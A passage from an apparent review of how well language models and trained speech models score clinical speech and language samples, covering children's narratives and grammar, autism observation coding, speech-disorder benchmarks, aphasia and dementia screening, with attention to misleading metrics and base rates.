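
Explicit wording, such as "one day" for the time or "very happy" for a reaction, helps the models. But they also tended to label a sentence based on a single word without accounting for that word's role. When a child said that the boy "wanted to reach for the balloon", Qwen3-max-preview marked an attempt as well as a goal. In another sentence, the boy was carrying sausages, and the same model marked the dog noticing them, although the child had not said so. A clinician who relied on these labels might credit a child with explaining a character's motives when the child had only named the objects in the picture.

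DeepSeek-R1's agreement with human raters was lowest on young adults' stories (0.69), even though the two raters agreed with each other most on those stories. Young adults more often packed several elements into one sentence or chose an unusual verb. Only three young adults took part, so this is weak evidence that stories people find easy to score can be hard for a model.

Human scores can also be unreliable. *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025) found that language models matched human scores more closely than simpler statistical models did. But a human expert who rescored some of the stories was in some cases a poor judge too.

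### Errors in children's grammar

Some grammatical errors are simple to mark, but others depend on what the child meant. Venturini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the same underlying model that inflated the aphasia scores, to mark errors in stories told by children aged four and five. They trained it on several thousand real utterances and added artificial examples of rarer errors.

On 687 test utterances, the resulting tool reproduced the human annotation exactly 93.6 per cent of the time. However, 600 of the utterances contained no errors, so a program that marked nothing would have scored 87 per cent. For the error labels, precision was 0.86 and recall 0.76, so the tool missed about one error in four. Some of the disagreements were not clear mistakes, because a reviewer who did not know which version came from the model accepted the model's version in 25 of 44 cases.

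Venturini and colleagues then ran the tool on 13,637 more utterances from the same collection of stories. Reviewers judged 84 per cent of its labels correct. In most of the other cases, the tool had marked an error where there was none. The reviewers also checked 2,200 utterances that the tool had not marked and found only seven probable missed errors.

The tool was good at finding a missing third-person -s, as in "He want cookies", with an F1 of 0.86. But it also tended to report a missing -s when the child was talking about the past. For example, it might mark "hurt" in "Yesterday he hurt his knee" as "hurts" without its ending, although "hurt" is the correct past form. This error matters because a missing ending can be a clinical sign. The tool also cannot mark missing words. In "Doggie running", from the earlier example, it would not report that "is" is missing, and might treat the -ing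 as the error.

### Judging a whole conversation

Results are weakest on tasks that require an overall impression of how someone communicates. Two studies from late 2026 tested such tasks using standard observations of children. Both used automatic transcripts, so some of the errors come from speech recognition rather than scoring.

The first concerns the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change (BOSCC), which measures whether an autistic child's social communication changes during treatment. The child plays and talks with an examiner for 12 minutes, and a trained coder scores each half by answering a chain of yes-or-no questions for every item. Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, tested open models on two speech-related items. Their dataset had 163 recordings of 38 children, seven of whom were autistic.

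For back-and-forth exchanges on a topic, the best accuracy without examples was 33.6 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. For echoed or stereotyped speech, it was 26.3 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. Four examples raised accuracy on exchanges to 37.9 per cent but did not help with echoed or stereotyped speech. A model had to answer every question on the coder's path correctly, so a near miss counted as a failure. But Gemma 4 12B, the strongest model overall, was no better than chance on three of the six individual questions about exchanges.

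Some of the errors came from the transcripts. The recogniser turned "A cookie!" into "I'm cookie", which Gemma treated as an unusual self-reference by the child. Adding speaker labels helped in 12 of 14 comparisons. Gemma also misapplied the BOSCC criteria. In one case, a child choosing a door said "number one", and the examiner asked where number one was. Under the criteria this continues the same exchange, but Gemma did not count it. Gemma's accuracy fell to about chance when it was given the recording instead of the transcript.

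The second study used the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2), in which a clinician scores a child's behaviour after a session that can last an hour or more. In *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, on eight speech-based items, each scored 0, 1 or 2. They measured the model's agreement with the clinician's scores using a weighted kappa, which treats a two-point disagreement as worse than a one-point one. On 40 test children, kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.30 across methods and was highest for the simplest, which gave the model the full transcript and the scoring criteria. No second clinician scored the sessions, so the model's agreement can't be compared with agreement between clinicians.

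The model gave too many middle scores. For social responses, it gave 37 of the 40 children a 1. For stereotyped language, it gave 31 of them a 1, although the clinicians had given 31 of the 40 a 0. Yet the probabilities behind the model's scores contained more information than the scores themselves. When Lin and colleagues ranked the children by these probabilities, the ranking matched the clinicians' order for 91 per cent of the pairs whose clinician scores differed by two points. Adjusting the probabilities to correct the bias towards the middle raised kappa from 0.30 to 0.46. But the researchers devised this analysis after seeing the main results, and a similar correction did not clearly help a second model. A clinician using an ordinary chatbot would also see only the final score, not the probabilities.

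Lin and colleagues also wrote artificial sessions to find out what distorts the models' scores. Mixing ordinary and unusual behaviour had the largest effect. On items that depend on how often something happens, one unusual episode out of four moved the score more than 40 per cent of the way to the score for four unusual episodes. This is not always a mistake, because clinicians also give some rare behaviours extra weight. But most long conversations contain both kinds of behaviour, and a model that gives too much weight to one odd remark could make an ordinary child look impaired.

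### Can examples teach a model the clinicians' standard?

Lin and colleagues tested whether showing a model cases scored by clinicians helps it use the scale as clinicians do. They replaced the correct scores in the examples with wrong ones. Agreement was 0.25 when the examples had correct scores and 0.23 when they had wrong ones. With a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was 0.26 in both cases.

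The wrong scores changed about a third of Qwen's answers, though some of these changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. Of the changed answers, 45 became right and 38 became wrong. The study included only 40 children, too few to rule out a small benefit from correct examples.

Pittman and colleagues did not try wrong labels in their aphasia study, so it is unclear whether their examples taught the models what makes a word informative or only prompted them to mark more words. Llama's unchanged kappa suggests that it only marked more words, while Qwen's and Mistral's improvement suggests that they learned at least something about which words are informative.

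Fine-tuning a model seems to work better than showing it a few examples. *TalkTag*, the grammar tool described above, is one case, and *From free association to free parameters* describes another. Researchers fine-tuned five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) to rate psychological narratives on two scales. The average of the five models' ratings fell within the accepted distance of the experts' ratings for 97 per cent of narratives on one scale and 92 per cent on the other. Small models can therefore learn to apply expert standards, but they need many scored samples, which few clinics have. A model fine-tuned on one kind of sample also may not work on another.

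### Repeatability

Clinicians often compare a patient's samples from before and after treatment. The comparison only works if the same speech would get the same score both times.

Small changes to the prompt can greatly change a model's scores. By the calculation above, Qwen2.5-7B counted about 19 of every 100 words as informative when the prompt had no examples and about 75 when it did. If a clinician improved the prompt between two assessments, a patient who had not changed might appear to have recovered dramatically. Model settings can also affect accuracy. On BOSCC transcripts without speaker labels, Gemma's accuracy for exchanges fell from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent when it was set to reason before answering.

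The result can also depend on which transcripts are used for the examples and which for the test. Phi-3-mini had an F1 of 0.66 with one split of the transcripts and 0 with another. Llama's F1 varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.006 across the five splits. But its F1 is a poor guide to stability, as it is to accuracy, because a model that accepts nearly everything will score about the same each time.

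There is less evidence on how much a model's answers vary between identical runs. Pittman and colleagues turned off the model's randomness to avoid this variation. Prescott and colleagues asked each question five times and used the most common answer, which should make the result more stable, but an ordinary user asks only once. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this variation.

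Conventional software does not have this problem. *LeCoder* (Hu, DuVal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that classifies the errors people with aphasia make when naming pictures. It calculates how similar the response is to the target word in meaning and in sound. For example, turning "cat" into "kitten", which has five sounds, takes three changes, so their similarity in sound is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40. The program compares these similarities with thresholds fitted to experts' decisions, so the same pair of words always gets the same label. Its accuracy was high when measured against trained coders. But the method depends on knowing which word the person was trying to say, which is often unclear in conversation.

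### Chatbots and children's language samples

Some therapists may already be using general chatbots to score transcripts. AI for Education's *Calculate MLU in a Language Sample* provides a ready-made prompt for finding a child's mean length of utterance. The prompt instructs ChatGPT or another chatbot to act as an expert speech-language pathologist, analyse the pasted sample and calculate the figure.

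The prompt does not specify whether to count words or morphemes, how to divide the talk into utterances, or what to leave out. For the three utterances in the earlier example, counting words instead of morphemes would lower the mean from 3.33 to 2.67. Julia's score fell below the typical range by much less than that.

Published accuracy figures for this use are hard to find. In the Speech Pathology Australia podcast episode *AI and Language Sample Analysis* (2025), Darin Woolpert and Michael Cannizzaro discuss what generative AI does well and badly with language samples, and why clinicians need their own knowledge to use it. The episode's notes link to a 2024 conference poster on ChatGPT and Spanish samples. Neither replaces a published comparison with trained raters. The studies of children's grammar and stories are the closest substitute, but none of them tested whether a chatbot calculates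 mean length of utterance correctly. A clinician can avoid a chatbot's arithmetic errors by using CLAN or SALT for the count, but would still have to check the transcript and the error codes.

### Why the tests use small models, and what larger ones might change

Most of the poor results above come from small models that researchers can run on their own computers. Researchers use these models mainly to protect privacy, because patient recordings are sensitive and a commercial service would receive the transcript. Lin and colleagues kept all recordings and transcripts on their own servers. Running a model locally also lets a clinic keep the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw its model. Pittman and colleagues chose models that fit on a single graphics processor, which a clinic or university could realistically own.

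Cost is a less convincing reason. Zhao and colleagues paid 0.66 yuan to have DeepSeek-R1 score all 64 narratives through an online service, which took about half an hour. A smaller model on a rented processor took 38 hours, cost about 51 yuan and did much worse, with a kappa of 0.53 against DeepSeek-R1's 0.794. When the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 score all 414 narratives in their collection and people then checked the results, the work took an estimated 65 per cent less time than scoring by hand, though the saving depends on how carefully people check.

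None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026. *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research* used a fairly recent model, ChatGPT 5.2, but only to rate stories for originality, coherence and elaboration, which is not a clinical assessment. The kappa of 0.27 comes from small models from 2024 and does not show the limit of what AI can do. Pittman and colleagues suggest testing larger models on correct information units.

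Stronger models will probably do better on tasks where the transcript contains the answer, such as telling a goal from an attempt or deciding who "he" is. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest this. The gain is less certain for whole conversations, because the newer and larger models tested on them had no consistent advantage. On BOSCC exchanges, Qwen3.8-27B did no better than Qwen3.5-9B, a model a third of its size. Even a much better model may have to guess if a transcript doesn't show whether the child or the examiner was speaking.

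## Can a model tell disordered speech from typical speech?

Language models can also classify a whole sample, for example as typical or disordered speech. In tests on children's speech sounds and on aphasia, general language models did poorly unless they had been trained for the task.

### The Stanford benchmark

Patel, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Sound of Syntax*, describe the Stanford test of 15 models mentioned earlier. They used four existing collections of recordings of English- and French-speaking children. Typically, a pathologist says a word or phrase and the child repeats it. The research team labelled the recordings, and a certified speech-language pathologist reviewed the labels. The benchmark has five tasks:

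1. Decide whether the speech is typical or disordered, given the words the child was asked to say.
2. Transcribe the child's speech, so that a program can compare the result with those words. A mismatch counts as a disorder.
3. Transcribe the speech as accurately as possible.
4. Identify the type of disorder. In an articulation disorder, the child has trouble physically producing a sound, as with a lisp. In a phonological disorder, the errors follow a pattern, such as dropping final consonants ("ca" for "cat").
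5. Identify the main symptom, which may be a substitution ("gape" for "gate"), an omission ("gore" for "gorge"), an added sound or stuttering.

The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o family, Google's Gemini 2.0 and several smaller open models, all from 2025 or earlier. Some took audio as input and others took a transcript.

On the first task, the best untuned model was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, with a micro F1 of 0.556. Micro F1 equals accuracy when each recording gets exactly one label, so the model was right 55.6 per cent of the time. That is no better than a program that always answers "typical", which would have been right 56 per cent of the time on the version of the benchmark that Fürst and colleagues later used, where 523 of the 926 recordings were typical.

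Macro F1 is more informative here because it averages the separate F1 scores for each label, so a model cannot score well by ignoring one. No untuned model exceeded 0.425 on the first task, 0.320 on the type of disorder or 0.263 on the symptom.

Patel and colleagues compare these results with an F1 of 0.80 to 0.85, which they describe as typical of diagnostic systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. Stanford HAI's *Using AI to Streamline Speech and Language Services for Children* (2025) instead reports that the FDA recommends accuracy of at least 80 to 85 per cent, but Patel and colleagues' paper mentions no such recommendation. For the range, it cites a trial of software that detects diabetic eye disease and a review of chest X-ray software with European approval, so the range is a rough comparison from other fields of medicine.

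Some models probably scored low because they did not answer in the required form. Four models scored 0 on the first task, where guessing would get about half the answers right. Patel and colleagues suggest that three of them, from IBM's Granite family, did badly because their training focused on transcription and translation. The prompt, as printed, may also have contributed. It offers a choice between "typically developing" and "speech disorder" and requires a single-letter reply, but does not specify which letter stands for which.

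### High scores from flagging everyone

Patel and colleagues were surprised that most models scored higher on the second task, which only compares transcripts, than when asked for a diagnosis. Qwen-Audio-Chat, for example, scored 0 on diagnosis and 0.747 on the second task. But the paper's figures suggest a less interesting explanation for the difference.

Suppose a program marks every recording as disordered, and a share d of them really are. Its accuracy is d. Its F1 is 2d/(1 + d) for disordered speech and 0 for typical speech, so

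macro F1 = d / (1 + d)

With d = 0.747 this gives 0.428, which is Qwen-Audio-Chat's reported macro F1. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an accuracy of 0.460 and a macro F1 of 0.315, which also fits the formula. Both models therefore seem to have flagged nearly every child. This would happen if their transcripts almost never matched the target words exactly, and both did transcribe badly. The two values of d differ, which suggests that the models were tested on different mixes of recordings. If so, Qwen-Audio-Chat's higher score does not show that it is the better model.

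On the same task, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy was 77 per cent for children aged five to seven, 45 per cent for the middle group and 28 per cent for those over ten. The macro F1 scores (0.435, 0.310 and 0.219) match the formula for a model that flags every child. The simplest explanation for the falling accuracy is therefore that the model flagged everyone and fewer of the older children had a disorder, rather than that it gets worse with older children.

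### Examples, reasoning and fine-tuning

Patel and colleagues tried several ways to improve the results. With a few worked examples in the prompt, four of the five OpenAI-based systems reached an accuracy of 71 or 72 per cent on the first task. Their macro F1 was still only 0.21 to 0.45, so they were probably giving the same answer for most samples. Letting three models vote did not beat the best single model either.

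Asking a model to reason step by step lowered scores for identifying symptoms. For identifying the type of disorder, it improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores but lowered GPT-4o's. To find out why, the researchers examined 200 chains of reasoning from each of four models. In a typical chain, the model first lists individual errors, such as "tai" for "kai" and "dow" for "cow". It then applies a rule, such as that a consistent shift from sounds made at the back of the mouth to sounds made at the front indicates a phonological disorder. When GPT-4o applied a rule, its final answer was right only 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A clinician could easily find such an explanation convincing, because the rule itself is correct.

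Fine-tuning had by far the largest effect. The researchers trained three Qwen models to transcribe children's speech, leaving out any child who appeared in the test. In one version, a disordered recording and a typical one had the same target text, which in effect taught the model to ignore the difference. In the other version, the researchers added an asterisk to every word of a disordered recording's transcript. Accuracy on the first task changed as follows:

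| Model | Untuned | Fine-tuned, no asterisks | Fine-tuned with asterisks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.455 | 0.67 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.556 | 0.54 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 0.447 | 0.36 | 0.314 |

(For the first two models, the paper gives slightly higher micro F1 scores with asterisks, 0.971 and 0.912, although the two measures should be equal.)

Two of the models did much better with the asterisks, but the third did worse. Oddly, the 7B model had the same score, 0.971, for detecting a disorder, identifying its type and identifying the symptom. An asterisk marks only whether speech is disordered, so it could hardly have taught the model to tell a lisp from a dropped consonant, and Patel and colleagues do not explain the match. The size of the overall gain is also uncertain, because it is given as over 30 per cent in the conference proceedings abstract but over 10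 per cent in the October 2025 preprint.

### A speech model trained for the task

Fürst and colleagues asked whether the task needs a language model. They used WavLM and similar speech models, which turn sound into numerical features rather than text, and added a component that chooses between the possible labels. They trained the system on 64 per cent of the benchmark's recordings, used another 16 per cent to choose settings, and tested it on the rest, which came from 53 children who had no recordings in the other two sets.

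They also split the job into steps. One model classifies speech as disordered or typical, and a second identifies the type or symptom in only the disordered recordings. The table compares macro F1 scores with those of the best untuned language models in Patel and colleagues' results.

| Task | Best untuned language model | Best speech model, single step | WavLM, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical or disordered | 0.425 | 0.956 | – |
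| Type of disorder | 0.320 | 0.599 | 0.697 |
| Symptom | 0.263 | 0.320 | 0.354 |

(Fürst and colleagues give the best language model's score on the first task as 0.535, which does not appear in the proceedings paper, but the gap is large either way.)

The single-step column is the fairer comparison for type and symptom. In the two-step version, the researchers removed typical speech from the second model's training and test recordings, so its scores do not seem to include errors carried over from the first step. Even the trained models did badly on symptoms. Some symptoms had only 29 recordings in the whole dataset, which leaves about six for testing.

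Fürst and colleagues conclude that speech models outperform language models, but for classification they compared their trained models only with untuned language models. Patel and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had a macro F1 of 0.951 on the first task, almost the same as WavLM's 0.956, though the test recordings may have differed. The advantage seems to come mainly from training on labelled examples rather than from the type of model.

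Training on labelled recordings plausibly helps because a general model has mostly learned to work out which word a speaker meant, so it may treat "gape" for "gate" as noise. The training rewards it for keeping the difference. It also shows the model how large a deviation the pathologists counted as a disorder, which a one-sentence prompt cannot convey. The labels have to come from outside the model. Patel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Omni-3B generate and check its own examples of disordered speech and then learn from them, but after five rounds its accuracy was 53 per cent, slightly lower than at the start.

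If the typical and disordered recordings come from different rooms or microphones, a trained model may learn to recognise those differences instead of disordered speech. Fürst and colleagues added noise to the training recordings partly to reduce this risk, but they did not test the models on recordings from another source, so the 0.956 result may not hold in a new clinic.

Neither study tested the strongest general models of late 2026, so neither shows how they would do. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, rating speaking proficiency. *OpenEnded* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 was not clearly better at it than Gemini 2.0, which suggests that general progress does not automatically improve judgements about speech, though Gemini 2.5 is itself an old model by now. New results are unlikely to appear on Stanford's own leaderboards. The benchmark is part of HELM, a Stanford testing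 framework that stopped adding evaluations to its official leaderboards in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. The recordings and code are public, so other researchers could still run the test.

### Finding agrammatic speech in aphasia

Some people with aphasia speak in short phrases that leave out words such as "is" and "the", which clinicians call agrammatic speech. Cong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of large language models*, tested whether models could detect it in transcripts from AphasiaBank, a research collection in which clinicians have marked agrammatic utterances. Each model received five consecutive utterances and classified one of them. In one example, the utterance to classify was "mother not happy", from a story about a boy who comes home wet.

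The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash with logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. It gives each feature of the text a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here the features (x) were pairs of neighbouring words, such as "mother not", with rare pairs counting for more. The program learned the weights (w) and the starting value (b) from 672 labelled examples. It has no grammar rules, but a missing "is" brings together two words that rarely appear side by side.

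On 74 real examples, half of them agrammatic, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.689, compared with 0.41 for Llama and 0.386 for Gemini, neither of which had been fine-tuned. Cong and colleagues also fine-tuned both language models on a mixture of real and artificial utterances, but for this task they tested the fine-tuned versions only on artificial utterances written by GPT-4o-mini. Logistic regression again scored highest, with 0.758 against 0.653 for Llama and 0.508 for Gemini. How well the fine-tuned models would do on real agrammatic speech is still unknown.

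The artificial utterances are an imperfect substitute for real speech. Twelve raters, some speech-language pathologists and others probably student research assistants, judged short passages that included both real and artificial speech. They recognised 65 per cent of the agrammatic utterances and 79 per cent of the others, or 72 per cent overall, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.33). Logistic regression's result on real speech is not far below that 72 per cent, although the test items were different. Five written utterances may be too little for anyone to judge reliably.

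Fine-tuned language models performed best on a second task, where Llama scored 0.887 and logistic regression 0.701. This task was to predict whether an utterance had above-average surprisal, a measure of how improbable its words are given the words before them. However, GPT-2, an earlier language model, had calculated the surprisal, so the models were predicting another language model's output. Cong and colleagues say clearly that the result is not a clinical validation.

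### Judging how severe aphasia is

Cong and colleagues also ran an exploratory test of whether a model could judge severity, using transcripts from 482 people with aphasia. They asked Llama-3.1-1B, a very small model from 2024, to rate the aphasia as latent, mild, moderate or severe. The correct answers came from each speaker's score on a standard aphasia test, which also covers abilities that may not show in a transcript.

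Three of the four prompts gave an accuracy of 31 to 33 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. The fourth, which described typical patterns of aphasic speech, gave only 16 per cent. Each prompt pushed the model towards one answer. When the prompt included worked examples, the model classified 57 per cent of the severe cases as mild.

The model's explanations were sometimes plainly wrong. It rated one person with mild aphasia as severe partly because the speaker had said "soccer" instead of "football". The test was also unnecessarily hard, because it labelled every utterance with the speaker's overall severity, and someone with mild aphasia can produce both perfect and badly broken sentences. Results from a model this small are weak evidence of what a large one could do, but the example shows the risk of accepting a severity rating because it comes with reasons.

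### What a good score means in a school

Suppose a school uses a classifier to screen all its 10,000 pupils, 5 per cent of whom have a speech disorder, and sends those it flags to a speech-language pathologist. The classifier's sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity are both 95 per cent. A specificity of 95 per cent means that it clears 95 per cent of the children without a disorder.

There are 500 children with a disorder, and the classifier flags 475 of them and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,500, which is another 475. Half of all the flags are therefore false alarms, even though the classifier is right about 95 per cent of the children. In general,

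share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of children who have the disorder. The same classifier gives very different results as this share changes:

| Children with a disorder, per 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Share of flags that are right | F1 for disordered speech |
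|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 900 | 855 | 455 | 45 | 65% | 0.77 |
| 500 | 475 | 475 | 25 | 50% | 0.66 |

The top row resembles a balanced test set, with equal numbers of typical and disordered recordings, which researchers often use so that a model has enough examples of both. The other rows are closer to an ordinary school, since Patel and colleagues estimate that 5 to 9 per cent of American children have a speech disorder that needs care. WavLM's results are roughly those of the classifier in this example, so even the model with the best published score could produce about as many false alarms as correct flags in such a school.

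Cong and colleagues' test of agrammatic speech has the same problem. They matched all 373 utterances marked as agrammatic with an equal number of others. AphasiaBank also supplied 6,000 utterances for their surprisal task, so at most about 6 per cent of the available utterances were marked. If logistic regression correctly classified 69 per cent of each kind, only around one in eight of the utterances it flagged as agrammatic in unselected transcripts would be agrammatic.

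As with correct information units, F1 also makes a model look better than it is when most cases are positive. *Exploiting large language models for diagnosing autism associated language disorders* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 463 interview excerpts, of which 327 were positive. Flagging every excerpt would give an F1 of 0.83, and two of the models compared scored almost exactly that. That score is within the range that Patel and colleagues treat as a clinical standard, although flagging every excerpt would give a clinician no information.

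Whether 475 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a child is flagged. If every flag leads to a proper assessment, clinicians see 950 children instead of 10,000 and find all but 25 of those who need help. That could be worthwhile where there is otherwise no screening. But Patel and colleagues estimate that there is only one clinician for every 20 affected children, so extra assessments mean longer waits for others. A stricter setting might have a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, which would cut the false alarms to 95 but miss 100 children.

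How well people do the same job also matters. The language-model system in *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* flagged preschoolers who needed help about as well as a human expert did.

### Why a label is not a diagnosis

The benchmark allows only one disorder and one symptom per recording. When a child had several, the team chose the most prominent. A clinician has to notice all of them because each may need its own treatment.

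One short recording also may not contain enough evidence to identify the type of disorder. A child who says "gape" for "gate" may be physically unable to make a "t", or may make it easily in "top" and replace it only at the ends of words. The first would suggest an articulation disorder and the second a phonological one. A clinician can find out by asking the child to say more words, but the classifier has to assign a label from the recording alone.

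People assign the labels by listening, and Ameli, Nik Ravesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Application of machine learning techniques to automate speech mispronunciation detection* that such judgements can vary between raters. A model that perfectly reproduces one team's labels therefore also reproduces that team's rating habits.

Some labels are narrower than their names suggest. Everyone in the autism study had already been diagnosed, and the models had to decide whether an examiner had noted repetitive or odd phrasing. Even a perfect score would not show that the models could tell autistic people from people without autism.

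A speech sample may not contain the evidence needed to identify the type of aphasia. Clinicians identify the type from how fluently someone speaks, how well they understand others and whether they can repeat what they hear. People with conduction or anomic aphasia speak fluently and understand fairly well, and the two types differ mainly in repetition. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) merges these types in its classifier because telling a story does not test repetition. To tell them apart, a clinician has to ask the person to repeat something.

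## Can speech analysis detect dementia or mental illness?

Dementia, psychosis and depression affect much more than language, so a speech sample shows only some of their effects, whereas it is direct evidence of aphasia, which is a loss of language. Researchers nevertheless report accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent for detecting Alzheimer's disease from about a minute of speech. Most of those figures come from a single collection of recordings, and accuracy often falls on new recordings.

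### How illness can change speech

People with Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, often have trouble finding words. Suppose two people describe the Cookie Theft picture, in which a boy on a tipping stool reaches for a cookie jar. One says, "The boy's stealing cookies and his stool's about to fall." The other says, "He's up there getting those, and that thing is going." Both descriptions have ten words, but the second is what clinicians call empty speech. It conveys very little because pronouns and vague words have replaced the nouns.

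Patients may also use fewer words and take longer to say them. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) used training recordings in which people with cognitive impairment averaged 83 words in 87 seconds, while the comparison group averaged 114 words in 69 seconds.

Psychosis, which involves losing touch with reality and is typical of schizophrenia, can loosen the connections between a person's ideas. A speaker may move from a bus journey to the colour of buses to the sun, with only a word linking each idea to the next. People with depression may talk slowly, pause for a long time before answering, and dwell on failure or loss.

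None of these signs belongs to a single illness. Tiredness and depression can both slow speech, and vocabulary depends partly on schooling.

### The standard dementia recordings

Most of the evidence on dementia comes from the Pitt corpus, a collection of recordings, made over several years, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe the Cookie Theft picture. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* how the organisers of two shared challenges, ADReSS in 2020 and ADReSSo in 2021, selected recordings from the corpus, reduced the noise, and matched patients and controls for age and sex. All teams in a given challenge used the same training and test recordings, which made their results easier to compare.

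| Collection | Recordings of patients | Recordings of controls | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 309 | 243 | – |
| ADReSS | 78 | 78 | Selected from Pitt |
| ADReSSo | 122 | 115 | Selected from Pitt |
| Lu | 27 | 29 | Separate |

### Asking a model for a diagnosis

The simplest method is to give a model the recording or transcript and ask whether the speaker has dementia. General models have done badly at this. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (Wang, Rezaii and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one of the models from the Stanford benchmark. It classified 52 per cent of the ADReSS test recordings correctly, and half of those recordings come from patients. *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash some worked examples as well,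 and it reached 64 per cent. When Sun and colleagues tested five audio models, Qwen2-Audio labelled almost everyone healthy and Audio Flamingo 3 labelled almost everyone ill. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but none of these studies tested them.

Models that work from transcripts can detect cognitive impairment fairly well if they are given good examples. Taherinezhad and colleagues tested nine text models on 71 people, 35 of whom had cognitive impairment. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored an F1 of 0.65, about the same as flagging everyone (0.66). The best results with examples reached 0.81, using the transcripts closest to the average for each group. Fine-tuning gave 0.83 for a small Llama model and 0.80 for GPT-4o, but 71 people are too few to rank scores that close together.

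Transcripts that mark pauses can also help language models assess dementia. In *Reading between the Lines* (2026), models rated the severity of dementia from clinical interviews. Mistral 3.1's ratings were off by an average of 1.29 points with human transcripts and 1.17 points with automatic transcripts that marked pauses.

Models can give reasons for a diagnosis, but Wang, Rezaii and colleagues warn that these reasons can be invented or inconsistent. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the diagnoses, had it write explanations for them, and then trained Qwen on the results. In their best system, the model still wrote out its reasons, but a small classifier then made the decision from the numbers inside the model. This system reached 89.5 per cent on ADReSS, against 87.5 per cent for a combination of two older, smaller models, which is a difference of one recording on the standard test set of 48.

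The same small classifier reached 87.5 per cent using the internal numbers of an unmodified Qwen, which scored 52 per cent when simply asked. Those numbers therefore contained information about dementia that Qwen's answers did not reflect.

### Text embeddings and LSEAD

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that similar texts have similar lists. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LSEAD*, describe a dementia screening system that uses embeddings and can run entirely on a hospital's own computers. Whisper first transcribes the recording. Zephyr-7B-β, an open language model from 2023, then turns each of the N pieces of the transcript into a list of numbers h, and the program averages them:

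e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, compresses the result into a shorter list that keeps most of the variation between speakers. Logistic regression, the simple method that also beat language models at finding agrammatic speech, then turns this list into a probability of Alzheimer's disease.

Wang, Huang and colleagues combined the ADReSS and ADReSSo recordings, trained the system on 274 of them and tested it on the other 119. Its accuracy was 90.0 per cent on the test recordings but averaged only 81.4 per cent in cross-validation, where the researchers repeatedly held back a fifth of the training recordings for testing. Some of the difference may be luck, since a result of 90 per cent on 119 recordings is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83 to 94 per cent.

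Some speakers may also have been in both the training and the test set. The two challenges together have 393 recordings, but the Cookie Theft part of the Pitt corpus has only 291 speakers, according to *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Some people must therefore appear more than once, and the LSEAD paper describes no step to keep each person's recordings in the same set. A system can score well on a speaker from the training set by picking up that person's habits rather than signs of dementia.

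To show that LSEAD generalises, its developers trained it on data from one of two challenges, ADReSS and ADReSSo, and tested it on the other. They reported scores of about 87 per cent in both directions. However, both challenges draw on the Pitt corpus, so this is not an independent test. The figures also do not fit the stated test sets. For the test on ADReSS, the paper gives a recall of 82.9 per cent, which is impossible with that set's 24 patients but matches 29 of the 35 patients in ADReSSo.

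The system is meant for early screening, but it tended to miss the mildest cases. The patients it missed averaged 23.8 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short cognitive test scored out of 30, compared with 19.4 for those it detected.

### Surprisal

Another method uses surprisal, the measure of improbable wording from the study of agrammatic speech. For each word,

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

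A language model estimates the probability of each word from the words before it, and less probable words have higher surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. After "the boy is reaching for the cookie", "jar" has a low surprisal and "sun" a very high one. The average surprisal over a transcript shows how predictable the speech is.

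A high average surprisal is not necessarily a sign of illness, because a witty description is also hard to predict. Empty speech may even have a low average because it consists of very common words. One approach to dementia therefore uses two language models, one adapted to patients' speech and the other to healthy people's, and checks which assigns the transcript the lower surprisal. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues list an accuracy of 86.4 per cent on ADReSS for a version of this method that uses Mistral, which is close to the results from embeddings.

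### What else differs between the groups

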